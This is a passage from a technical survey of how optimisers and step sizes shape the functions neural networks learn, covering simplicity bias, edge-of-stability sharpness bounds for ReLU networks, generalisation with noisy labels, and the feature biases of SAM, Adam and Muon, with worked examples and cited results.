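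Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias on functions that map seven bits to 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions. They call a function simple if a compression algorithm can greatly shorten the list of its 128 outputs. If a network trains on 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, and a learner that chose uniformly at random among them would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

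The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks that generalised well, the probability of drawing any one function roughly halved with each bit, so the million or so functions with a complexity of 20 bits were together as likely as the 10³⁰ or so with a complexity of 100 bits. Ignoring constant factors, a 20-bit target has a p of about one in a million, the value used in the counting example above. By the counting argument, networks therefore generalise well from few examples when the target is simple, but need many more when it is complex.

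A bias towards simplicity helps only if it is strong enough. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the weights from a wider distribution in tanh networks, whose activation function flattens out for large inputs. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. Training with SGD did not make up for the weaker bias, and these networks generalised much worse on simple targets than those with the stronger bias. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

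One difficulty with this experiment is that SGD also starts from the random weights, so a wider distribution may harm training itself, as it did in Chiang and colleagues' comparison. However, Mingard and colleagues could predict which functions SGD would find by combining how often each function occurs under random weights with how well it fits the data, without using the course of training.

An earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard and colleagues, 2021), compared SGD directly with random choice. In Bayesian terms, the frequency of a function under random weights is its prior probability, and keeping only the functions that fit the training data gives the posterior. Guess-and-check samples from this posterior exactly. The paper reports that SGD finds functions with probabilities close to their posterior probabilities, and so treats the optimiser as a secondary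 influence. Peleg and Hein object that the method for estimating the posterior assumes infinitely large layers. In their own comparison, which does not need this assumption, SGD clearly differs from random choice.

### What this leaves for the optimiser

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to improve a network that already does. Simplicity bias mainly answers the first question. It explains why random weights that fit only 16 training images can reach 83 per cent accuracy, but not the further rise to 96 per cent. Peleg and Hein suggest that this rise occurs because SGD keeps moving the class boundary away from the training images after classifying them correctly, and does so more effectively in larger layers.

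Optimisers also have to find a solution. A function that assigns ten classes at random fits 600 images with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Simplicity bias makes a fit far more likely, but not enough to make guess-and-check practical for training. For the same reason, nobody has compared guess-and-check with gradient descent on a full-sized image dataset, where the remaining gap between them would matter most.

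Most of these experiments compare solutions only by test error or accuracy, so even equal scores would not show that SGD and guess-and-check choose the same functions. The two methods differ in at least one way that does not depend on volume, because guess-and-check can return a solution of any sharpness, while gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size.

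## ReLU regression: how the step size limits the learned function

A short calculation gives the bound that the step size places on sharpness. For small ReLU networks trained with squared loss, this bound also restricts which functions the network can learn, and an exact formula describes the restriction.

### Why gradient descent leaves sharp minima

When the weights are a distance r from a minimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the slope of the loss is about λr. A step of size η changes the distance to r − ηλr, which multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is below −1, which happens when λ is greater than 2/η.

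With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15 the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands half as far away on the other side. At a curvature of 25 the factor is −1.5, and a distance of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in 18 steps.

A network has one such factor for each eigenvector, and the steepest direction is the first to become unstable. A minimum is therefore stable, meaning that gradient descent can stay there, only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that SGD must meet the same condition, because its steps follow the full gradient on average. The condition is not sufficient for SGD, since the noise in its steps can drive it away even from a minimum that meets it.

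Training often ends close to this limit. Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, describe how full-batch gradient descent usually proceeds. The largest eigenvalue rises until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value, which is called the edge of stability. On an exact parabola the weights would then diverge, but in a network the curvature varies, and the oscillations carry the weights towards flatter regions. The loss continues to fall on average, though not at every step. This description fits Kaur and colleagues' large-batch image classifiers, whose largest eigenvalue stayed close to 2/η.

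### From sharpness to slope

In the two-weight model a·w·x, a limit on sharpness also limits the learned function. If the label at x = 1 is s instead of 1, the model fits it with a line of slope s, and the sharpness a² + w² is at least 2|aw| = 2|s|. A minimum is stable only if its sharpness is at most 2/η, so no slope steeper than 1/η is stable. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle on a slope steeper than 10.

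The weights (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) both give a slope of 4, but the sharpness is 8 at the first setting and 64.25 at the second. Since the limit is 20, gradient descent cannot stay at the second setting. It can still learn the function by reaching the first, because a step size excludes a function only when the function's flattest implementation is too sharp.

If the label is 12, even the flattest implementation has a sharpness of 24. Gradient descent with η = 0.1, starting from (1, 1), then never fits the example and ends up alternating between slopes of about 6.4 and 15.6.

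Only one function in this model fits the example, so the step size can only affect whether training finds it. A ReLU network with at least as many hidden units as training examples can fit the same data with infinitely many functions, so the step size can also affect which of them training finds.

### The bound for networks with one input

Mulayoff and colleagues studied networks with a single number as input and one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases, trained with squared loss. Such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces joined at kinks, where a hidden unit switches on or off. The second derivative f″ is zero along each piece, so its total absolute value is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks.

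Their theorem concerns minima that fit every training example and have no kink exactly on a training input. If such a minimum is stable for step size η, its function satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The left side adds up the changes in slope after multiplying each one by the weight g at that kink. Outside the range of the training inputs, g is zero. Inside it, g(x) is the smaller of two quantities, one for the inputs on each side of x. For the inputs to the right, the quantity is

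g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²),

where X is a training input chosen at random. The first factor is the squared share of inputs to the right of x, the second is their average distance from x, and the third depends on their mean. The quantity for the left side has the same form, with x − X as the distance.

The table gives g for many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. It also gives the largest change in slope that the theorem allows if the function has only one kink.

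| Position of the kink | Weight g | Largest change in slope, η = 0.1 | Largest change in slope, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 68 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0195 | 486 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 | 8,700 |
| Beyond 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

A larger step size forces the learned function to be smoother, but mainly in the middle of the data. Near the edge, the step size barely constrains the function.

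The proof uses the same inequality as the two-weight model. At a minimum that fits the data, the curvature depends on how strongly the outputs on the training examples respond to the weights. For a hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, one part of the curvature grows with v² and another with w². Their sum is at least a multiple of |vw|, the size of the change in slope at the unit's kink. The multiple is small when the unit is active on few examples, because its weights do not affect the outputs on the others. The output bias adds 1, so every weight setting that computes f has a largest eigenvalue of at least 1 + 2∫|f″|g. Requiring the largest eigenvalue to be at most 2/η gives the theorem. The lower bound holds even for the flattest weight setting that computes f, so it restricts the function and not just the weights.

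Mulayoff and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with 80 hidden units on ten random points. They used 200 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5, with the same starting weights each time. In the 183 runs they analysed, the final sharpness followed the limit 2/η, and the functions became smoother as the step size grew. The function learned with a large step was flat in the centre but bent strongly outside the range of the data, where g is zero. In another run, they tripled the step size as training approached a minimum. The loss jumped, and training settled at a different minimum with a smoother function.

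With standard starting weights, all step sizes below a threshold led to the same minimum, which was already flat enough to be stable at each of them. The bound still held in those runs, but something other than the step size had determined the solution.

The theorem excludes solutions with kinks exactly at training inputs, but very smooth solutions tend to have them. A second theorem covers these solutions but adds a term that is small only if the network has few more units than the function needs. Mulayoff and colleagues point out that the effect of stability also depends on the architecture, since in deep linear networks minima with different functions can be equally sharp. Stability may then select among weight settings without favouring any function.

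*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) shows that flat minima also limit the gradient of the learned function with respect to its input. The argument uses the fact that the first layer multiplies its weights by the inputs.

### Noisy labels

A smooth function that passes through every training point can still predict poorly, and Mulayoff and colleagues did not prove a bound on test error. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved one in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, for the case where each label is the value of a true function plus random noise.

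No flat solution fits noisy labels exactly. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, so that neighbours are 2/n apart, and noise moves each label by about σ. A function that passes through all the labels must change slope by roughly σn at each example, or about σn² in total. The bound for stable minima then requires the step size η to be at most of order 1/n². With ten times as many examples, gradient descent would need a step size about a hundred times smaller to fit the noise, however many hidden units the network has.

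With an ordinary step size, training therefore ends at functions that do not fit every label. The remaining errors add a term to the Hessian. Qiao and colleagues bounded this term and showed that the weighted total of |f″| is at most 1/η − 1/2 plus a quantity of order σ + √MSE, up to logarithmic factors, where MSE is the mean squared error against the true function. The result applies to any weights at which the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η, even if training has not converged.

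This limits overfitting. Away from the ends of the data, the gap between training and test error shrinks to zero as the number of examples n grows. If training also brings the loss below the noise variance σ², the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/5), again up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as many examples reduce it about sixfold. No method can do much better on functions whose total second derivative is bounded, and the error of kernel ridge regression, a standard alternative, provably falls more slowly. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a low training loss, but it did in their experiments.

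The guarantee is weaker when the analysis covers the whole range of the data, not just the interior. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the full range. For one input, it guarantees a rate of only n^(−4/11), so ten times as many examples reduce the error bound by a factor of about 2.3. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/2) on the functions this constraint allows, because those functions can bend sharply near the ends of the range.

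### Many inputs

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the original bound to networks with several inputs, for solutions that fit the data exactly. Liang and colleagues removed the exact-fit condition and studied how well stable solutions generalise.

With d inputs, a hidden unit switches on along a flat boundary instead of at a single point. The bound now applies to a sum over the hidden units, in which each unit's size is multiplied by g at its boundary. A unit's size is the length of its incoming weight vector times the absolute value of its outgoing weight. If the inputs are uniform in a ball of radius 1 and the boundary is at distance t from the centre, g is roughly proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.5 this is 1/8 for one input but 1/4,096 for ten. As d grows, more of the data also lies near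 the surface. The outermost tenth of the radius holds 10 per cent of the points for one input and 65 per cent for ten.

For this distribution, Liang and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of n^(−2/(d+1)) for the worst stable solution and the worst distribution of labels. For solutions that weight decay keeps small, earlier work gives a rate of about n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. The table shows how many times more examples each rate requires to halve the gap.

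| Number of inputs d | Guarantee for stable solutions | Lower bound for stable solutions | Guarantee for small-norm solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 45 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.4 trillion | 1,448 | 16 |

The true rate is very uncertain because the two bounds are far apart. But with more than seven input variables, even the lower bound falls more slowly than the guarantee for small-norm solutions, so flatness alone protects less against overfitting than a penalty on the weights.

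The weakness comes from hidden units that are active on very few examples. The weight g contains the square of the share of examples on which a unit is active, so for a unit active on 1 per cent of them, that factor is 0.0001. A hundred such units, each active on a different 1 per cent, have a combined factor of 0.01, so they can have large weights and fit the noise on their own examples while the minimum stays flat. In high dimensions, the number of directions in which a boundary cuts off a small group of points grows exponentially with d. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

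They observed it in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest eigenvalue oscillated around 2.2, as the edge of stability predicts, and each hidden unit was active on at most about 10 per cent of the examples. The mean squared error against the noiseless function at the training inputs was about 1.105. Since the noise had a variance of 1, this means that the network had reproduced almost all of it. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, every unit stayed active and the error was about 0.055.

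This comparison changed the step size and the weight decay together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Other runs separate their effects better. With five inputs and no weight decay, raising the step size increased the number of units that were active on only a small subset of the examples, and the weights of the units that remained active grew. In one five-input experiment, a large step gave a higher error than a small one.

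The number of inputs also affected how much additional data helped. Liang and colleagues used a step size of 0.2 and varied the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512. With five inputs, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so ten times as many examples would reduce it by only about a fifth. With weight decay, it fell faster than n^(−0.5), so the same increase would reduce it by more than two thirds.

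### The shape of the data

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that the number of inputs matters less than how easily the hidden units can divide the data into small groups. This would help explain how networks can learn from photographs, which have thousands of pixels, even though the rate slows this much with the number of inputs.

If the inputs lie on a limited number of m-dimensional pieces, such as lines or planes, the guaranteed rate is about n^(−1/(2m+4)). For points on lines, halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples, whether the surrounding space has ten dimensions or five hundred. Along a line, a hidden unit can only create a kink, as in a network with one input, so the extra dimensions of the surrounding space no longer help it isolate examples.

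Data on the surface of a sphere are the opposite case, because a flat boundary can separate any one point from the rest. A network can therefore use one hidden unit per example. For n distinct inputs on a sphere of radius 1, with labels no larger than D in absolute value, such a network can fit every label, even if the labels are pure noise, with a largest eigenvalue of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. With D = 1 and 1,000 examples, this bound is 1.003, so the solution is stable for any step size up to about 1.99.

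The inputs in the XOR task also lie on a sphere, because all vectors of thirty signs have the same length. The network that memorised the task used the same construction, and the remedy is similar. If the hidden units have no bias and the inputs are uniform on the sphere, the guarantee improves to about n^(−1/4).

Experiments in 50 dimensions agree with the theory. With noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02 against the true function, so it had fitted the noise. The same training on points from 20 lines gave an error of 0.07. On the sphere, most hidden units were active on fewer than 10 per cent of the points, while on the lines many were active on 10 to 40 per cent.

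Real images do not lie exactly on lines or planes. To test whether approximate structure also helps, the researchers took 30,000 MNIST digits and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs, and labelled both with the same function plus noise. Gradient descent quickly fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but had still not fitted it on the digits after tens of thousands of steps. The errors on the digits were largest for images at the edge of the dataset, where g is small. This supports the explanation for a two-layer network, but nobody has proved a comparable bound for deep networks.

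### Logistic loss

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss or its multiclass extension, cross-entropy. With these losses, the step size constrains the learned function much less, because a network can lower the curvature just by making its predictions more confident.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, use this to construct a counterexample. For n evenly spaced inputs assigned arbitrarily to two classes, a ReLU network can give every example an output of size γ with the correct sign, with a largest eigenvalue of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 100 examples and γ = 20, this is about 0.0004, ignoring constants. The network has memorised the labels but is stable for very large step sizes. Under squared loss, fitting random labels on the same inputs would require a sharp minimum.

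Flatness still helps where the network's predictions remain uncertain. Qiao and Wang show that it limits how much the function bends between the leftmost and rightmost regions of uncertain predictions. If the network already generalises to some extent, its error in that interval falls at a nearly optimal rate. Assuming some generalisation rules out solutions that are confident everywhere and wrong.

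The step size may also have no lasting effect on a classifier. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with two hidden units and three training points: −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other. The largest eigenvalue can exceed 2/η during training, but the class boundaries converge to −½ and ½ for every constant step size that keeps the weights in the region containing the correct classifiers. After t steps the loss is about 5/(ηt), so a larger step reaches a given loss sooner. With squared loss, by contrast, the curvature at a minimum does not shrink as training continues, and the step size continues to rule out some functions.

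### When a smoother function predicts better

A limit on bending lowers test error when the function would otherwise bend to fit noise, but it can also prevent the network from learning a true function that bends sharply. For example, the slope of 20|x| changes by 40 at zero. For evenly spread inputs between −1 and 1, a step size of 0.1 allows a change of up to 68 there, but a step size of 0.5 allows only 10.7. At the larger step size, no network of this kind can fit the function at a stable minimum, even from noiseless data and with any number of hidden units.

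Qiao and colleagues saw both effects in their experiments with noisy labels. As they raised the step size, the error first fell, because the learned function had fewer kinks and so fit less of the noise. The error then rose, because the learned function could no longer fit the true one. The step size therefore acts much like the strength of an explicit smoothness penalty, and it has to be tuned to the data.

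Fojtik and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. In their basic setup, they trained a fully connected network with full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using the same starting weights for every step size and stopping each run at the same training loss. Up to a critical step size, the final sharpness and the size of the weights hardly changed. This was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach. Above it, sharpness fell in line with 2/η, while the sum of the absolute values of the weights rose. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed the same trade-off.

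Raising the step size above the critical value lowered test error, so the solutions with the smallest weights never had the lowest test error. On MNIST with squared loss, test error rose again as the step size increased further. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared loss.

A small model shows the conflict between low sharpness and small weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ and trains on one example with input (1, 2) and label 2. It can fit the example with w₁² = 0 and w₂² = 1, or with w₁² = 2 and w₂² = 0. The first solution has the smallest possible sum of squared weights, 1, but a sharpness of 16. The second has a sum of 2 and the lowest possible sharpness, 8. With a step size of 0.1, both are stable. With a step size of 0.2, sharpness can be at most 10, which excludes the first solution and requires w₂² to be at most 0.25.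 The two solutions can give different predictions on other inputs. For the input (1, 0), the first gives 0 and the second gives 2.

The training example doesn't show which prediction is right. Fojtik and colleagues calculated the expected error for regression with models of this form and found that neither the flattest solution nor the smallest-norm solution minimises it, although the smallest-norm solution does better. In a similarly simple classification model, the flattest solution does better.

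## Sparse, low-rank, simple or rich: the features different optimisers learn

Functions learned by different training methods can also rely on different properties of the input. A feature is a property that a hidden unit, or a combination of units, computes, such as the presence of a vertical edge in an image. The rank of a layer is the number of independent features in use. If one unit's output is always twice another's, the two units add only one to the rank. A layer's features are sparse if each input activates only a few units. Sparse features can still have a high rank. If a layer has a separate unit for each training example, each example activates only its own unit, but the rank equals the number of examples.

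Some differences in the features that optimisers learn come from the flatness of the minima they reach, but others come from how each optimiser turns gradients into updates and would arise even if all minima were equally flat.

### Flat solutions with identical units

*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the flattest interpolating solutions for one kind of two-layer network. The network sums the outputs of its hidden units, with every outgoing weight fixed at 1, and is trained with squared loss. Each unit applies an activation function φ to its total input z. If all training inputs have length 1, the Hessian trace at an interpolating solution is proportional to the sum of φ′(z)² over all units and training examples, where φ′ is the slope of φ.

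Suppose two units cube their total inputs, and their outputs must add up to 2 on a single example. If both units have a total input of 1, each slope is 3 and the squared slopes sum to 9 + 9 = 18. If one unit produces all the output, its total input is 1.26 and the sum is 22.7. The flattest solution therefore splits the output equally between the units.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove this for any number of units if φ always increases and its slope is strictly convex, as with z³ + z, and the training inputs are linearly independent. At every flattest solution, all units receive the same total input on each training example, so the layer has rank 1. Under one further condition on φ, SGD finds such a solution from any starting point if it adds fresh noise to the labels at every step and takes small enough steps. The theorem does not cover datasets with more examples than input dimensions, but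 in an experiment with six examples in five dimensions, the rank still fell to 2, the lowest that could fit the data.

The theorem connects flatness with simple features, but not with test error. It holds for any labels, so the flattest solution has rank 1 even if the labels are random.

The result also depends on the activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so with the same fixed outgoing weights the trace measures how many units are active on each example. If all the labels are positive, the minimum is one active unit per example. The active unit can be the same for every example, which gives rank 1, or different for each, which gives the highest possible rank. Flatness here favours sparse features but does not determine their rank.

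### Large steps and sparse features

Practitioners often train with a large step size first and reduce it later. During the first phase, the training loss can stop falling because each update overshoots. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found that a longer first phase nevertheless leads to lower test error, and that the features become sparser while the loss stays level.

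Sparsity here is measured by the average share of a layer's units that are active on a training image, counting units with nearly identical outputs as one. In the last block of DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, this share was typically 50 to 60 per cent after training with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with large ones. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or augmentation, test error was about 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones.

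Their explanation starts from the noise in SGD, which is proportional to the prediction errors and so persists while the loss stays high. In a simple model whose coefficients are products of two weights, the noise in each weight is also proportional to the size of the other weight. Such noise tends to shrink weights. For example, if each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, and ten of each leave about 6 per cent of it. The gradient restores the weights needed to fit the data, while the others shrink towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise similarly shrinks the gradients of the network's outputs in deeper networks. Under squared loss, smaller output gradients also mean a lower Hessian trace, so the same process would make the solution flatter.

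In the simple model, sparsity explains the lower test error, because the researchers generated the labels from only 20 of the 200 inputs. In the image classifiers, sparsity rises as test error falls, but Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether one causes the other. With small steps, the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights, so these networks may have done badly because those layers learned hardly any features, rather than because their features weren't sparse.

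Full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, did not generally find the sparsest solution in the simple model, even with a large step size. This may be related to Kaur and colleagues' finding that, with large batches, raising the learning rate kept lowering sharpness after test accuracy had levelled off.

### SAM and low-rank features

SAM reduces the rank of features as well as sharpness. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) measured rank as the number of principal components needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in a layer's outputs. In a middle layer of one large vision transformer, the rank was 387 with standard training and 250 with SAM. They found similar reductions in convolutional networks and in models that match images with captions, but in one network without attention layers, the rank of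 a later layer rose from 301 to 477.

A small ReLU network shows how this can happen. To a first approximation, SAM minimises the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. That length grows with the outputs of the active hidden units, so part of every SAM update lowers those units' total inputs. If a unit isn't needed to fit the data, its total input eventually becomes negative on every example and the unit switches off. In an experiment with labels generated by a network with three hidden units, SAM reduced the rank of a 100-unit network from 19 to 4. At the largest ρ, only ten units were active on any training example. The weights grew as ρ increased, so SAM does not work like weight decay.

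Deep networks can lose rank in other ways. In a vision transformer trained with SAM, the lower rank came mainly from the attention layers, and SAM did not reduce the number of active units.

SAM's accuracy does not consistently rise as the rank of its features falls, which is evidence against low rank explaining its higher accuracy. As ρ increased, rank kept falling, while test error first fell and then rose. Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced the last layer of an image-caption model to have low rank by passing its features through a narrow linear layer. One of the two retrieval errors fell from 23.3 to 22.7 per cent and the other rose from 22.2 to 22.9 per cent, whereas SAM cut the first by 4.7 percentage points and the second by 3.0. They conclude that low rank is a useful side effect of SAM, for example because the features take less space to store and are faster to search. Their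 test restricted only the last layer, so low rank in earlier layers might still contribute to accuracy.

### The norm behind each update rule

To turn a gradient into an update, an optimiser needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the update's size. Among all updates of size 1, the one that lowers the loss fastest depends on the norm. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) use this idea to compare optimisers.

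For example, a layer's gradient might be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which stretches the direction (1, 1) by 4 and the direction (1, −1) by 2. These factors are its singular values. The table shows the matrix that each optimiser subtracts from the weights for this gradient, before scaling by the step size.

| Optimiser | Norm | Rows of the update | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
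|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Euclidean: square root of the sum of squared entries | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam, first step | Largest entry | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | Spectral: largest singular value | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD moves twice as far in the strong direction as in the weak one. Muon replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, so it moves equally far in both. Adam divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. On the first step this leaves only the sign, so all entries have the same size, and in this example the weak direction disappears.

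The norm can also affect the solution that training approaches. Consider a linear classifier with two weights, trained with logistic loss on one example with input (1, 2) in the positive class. As in the earlier regression example, gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (1, 2), while using only the signs of the gradient moves them along (1, 1). Scaled to give the example an output of 1, the weights are (0.2, 0.4) and (1/3, 1/3). Of all weights that give this output, the first pair has the smallest Euclidean norm and the second has the smallest maximum entry. The first classifier gives the input (2, −1) an output of 0, and the second gives it 1/3.

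Gronich and Vardi extend this to networks with smooth activation functions. If the direction of the weights converges, it approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights, measured in the optimiser's own norm, that classify every example by a fixed margin. The proof requires a decaying learning rate, and a stationary point may not be the best solution.

### Simple and rich boundaries

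Networks trained with SGD also show a simplicity bias. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) constructed a task on which Adam shows less of this bias. In one version, the negative class is a cloud of points around (−0.375, 0), and the positive class is two clouds, one around (0.225, 0.3) and one around (0.225, −0.3). The positive clouds lie to the right of the negative one, above and below it, so the best boundary between the classes is bent.

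In a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent, all the hidden units learn to depend only on the first input, x₁, which carries the stronger signal, so the boundary is a straight vertical line. With Adam, some units depend on both inputs and the boundary bends. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient, with unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed outgoing weights. They also compared the straight line with a bent boundary that classifies a point as positive when 3x₁ + |x₂| is above zero. For example, the point (−0.05, 0.3) is closest to the upper positive cloud. The bent boundary classifies it correctly, because 3(−0.05) + 0.3 = 0.15, but the straight line does not.

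Few points lie where the boundaries disagree, so the choice of optimiser barely affects ordinary test error. Adam's error was about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points lower, depending on the version of the task.

The difference was much larger on shifted data. Vasudeva and colleagues added a red patch to images of the digit 0 and a green patch to images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours at test time. A network trained with Adam classified 86 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 66.6 per cent for SGD. The SGD network's predictions matched a linear model's on 95.5 per cent of the images, and the Adam network's matched on 84 per cent.

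They then fine-tuned larger pretrained models on four datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue it handles worst.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, SGD | Average accuracy, Adam | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam |
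|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 93.7% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 80.2% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 73.0% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The averages give every group equal weight. On the two image datasets, the differences in worst-group accuracy are smaller than the variation between runs. They are large on the text datasets, but on CivilComments the average also differs by almost 11 points. SGD may have trained that model less well, in which case the worst-group gap would not be evidence that the optimisers learn different kinds of features.

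Another experiment separates the features a network learns from how its last layer uses them. Each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95 per cent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0 per cent with SGD and 84.7 per cent with Adam. Both networks had therefore learned vehicle features that their original last layers made little use of, and the features learned with Adam were better.

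### When learning one feature at a time helps

Simplicity bias can also help on shifted data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) looked for drawbacks of Muon, an optimiser that has become popular because it trains models quickly. DeepSeek used it for its V4 model.

The analysis starts with a network without activation functions. Gradient descent from small weights learns the independent directions in the data one at a time, strongest first, and a direction of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all directions at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. If two directions have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, whereas simplified Muon learns the weak one in half the time it takes to learn the strong one.

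To test this in a convolutional network, they added a bright pixel to each MNIST image at a position that depended on the digit. A network could then classify images by either the digit or the pixel. When they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the SGD-trained network followed the digit more often, and the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. SGD also reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel, but this reversed when they made the pixel brighter in training.

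This helps reconcile their results with those of Vasudeva and colleagues. SGD first learns whichever feature has the stronger signal, which hurts when that feature is a misleading patch of colour and helps when the misleading feature is a faint pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from sharing what it learns between related tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations, where each source encoded the same four numbers in a different way. They used only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs for training. Networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the other 35. Its shared hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the number of features the task requires, while the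 simplified Muon network's had a higher rank.

They found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer could then also count in steps of −2 if it had been trained with SGD, but not if it had been trained with Muon or Adam.

The transformer result depends heavily on the setup. SGD lost its advantage when the researchers switched from squared loss to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or added the usual feed-forward layers. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon harms them, but it gives some support to the proposed mechanism. When the researchers let AdamW, a variant of Adam, update the weights only gradually, one attention head after another, it also learned the missing step, although success varied with the learning rate.

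### The hidden coordinates that Adam depends on

In the digit experiment, ordinary test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so which feature a network learns matters mainly when the data shift. Optimisers can also differ in ordinary test error when the training data leave much of the function undetermined.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied this using matrix factorisation with a product of two layers. Rotating the hidden coordinates between the layers leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. SGD and Muon then follow a rotated version of their original path, but Adam does not.

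The gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows why. If we rotate the hidden coordinates by 45 degrees, its rows become (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41), and Adam's first update has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). In the original coordinates, this update has rows (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), with equal strength in both directions. Without the rotation, Adam's first update would have left out the weak direction. The rotation does not change the Hessian's eigenvalues, so width cannot explain why Adam's updates differ.

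Singh used nine optimisers to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from measurements, running each until the training loss was below 10⁻⁷. Because the measurements are Gaussian, the relative error in the recovered matrix is also the typical relative error on new measurements. At each optimiser's best step size, this error was at most 0.313 in every run of the four optimisers that are equivariant to the rotation, which include gradient descent and Muon, and at least 0.337 in every run of the other five. Adam's error averaged 0.570, and the matrix it recovered had an effective rank of 14.5.

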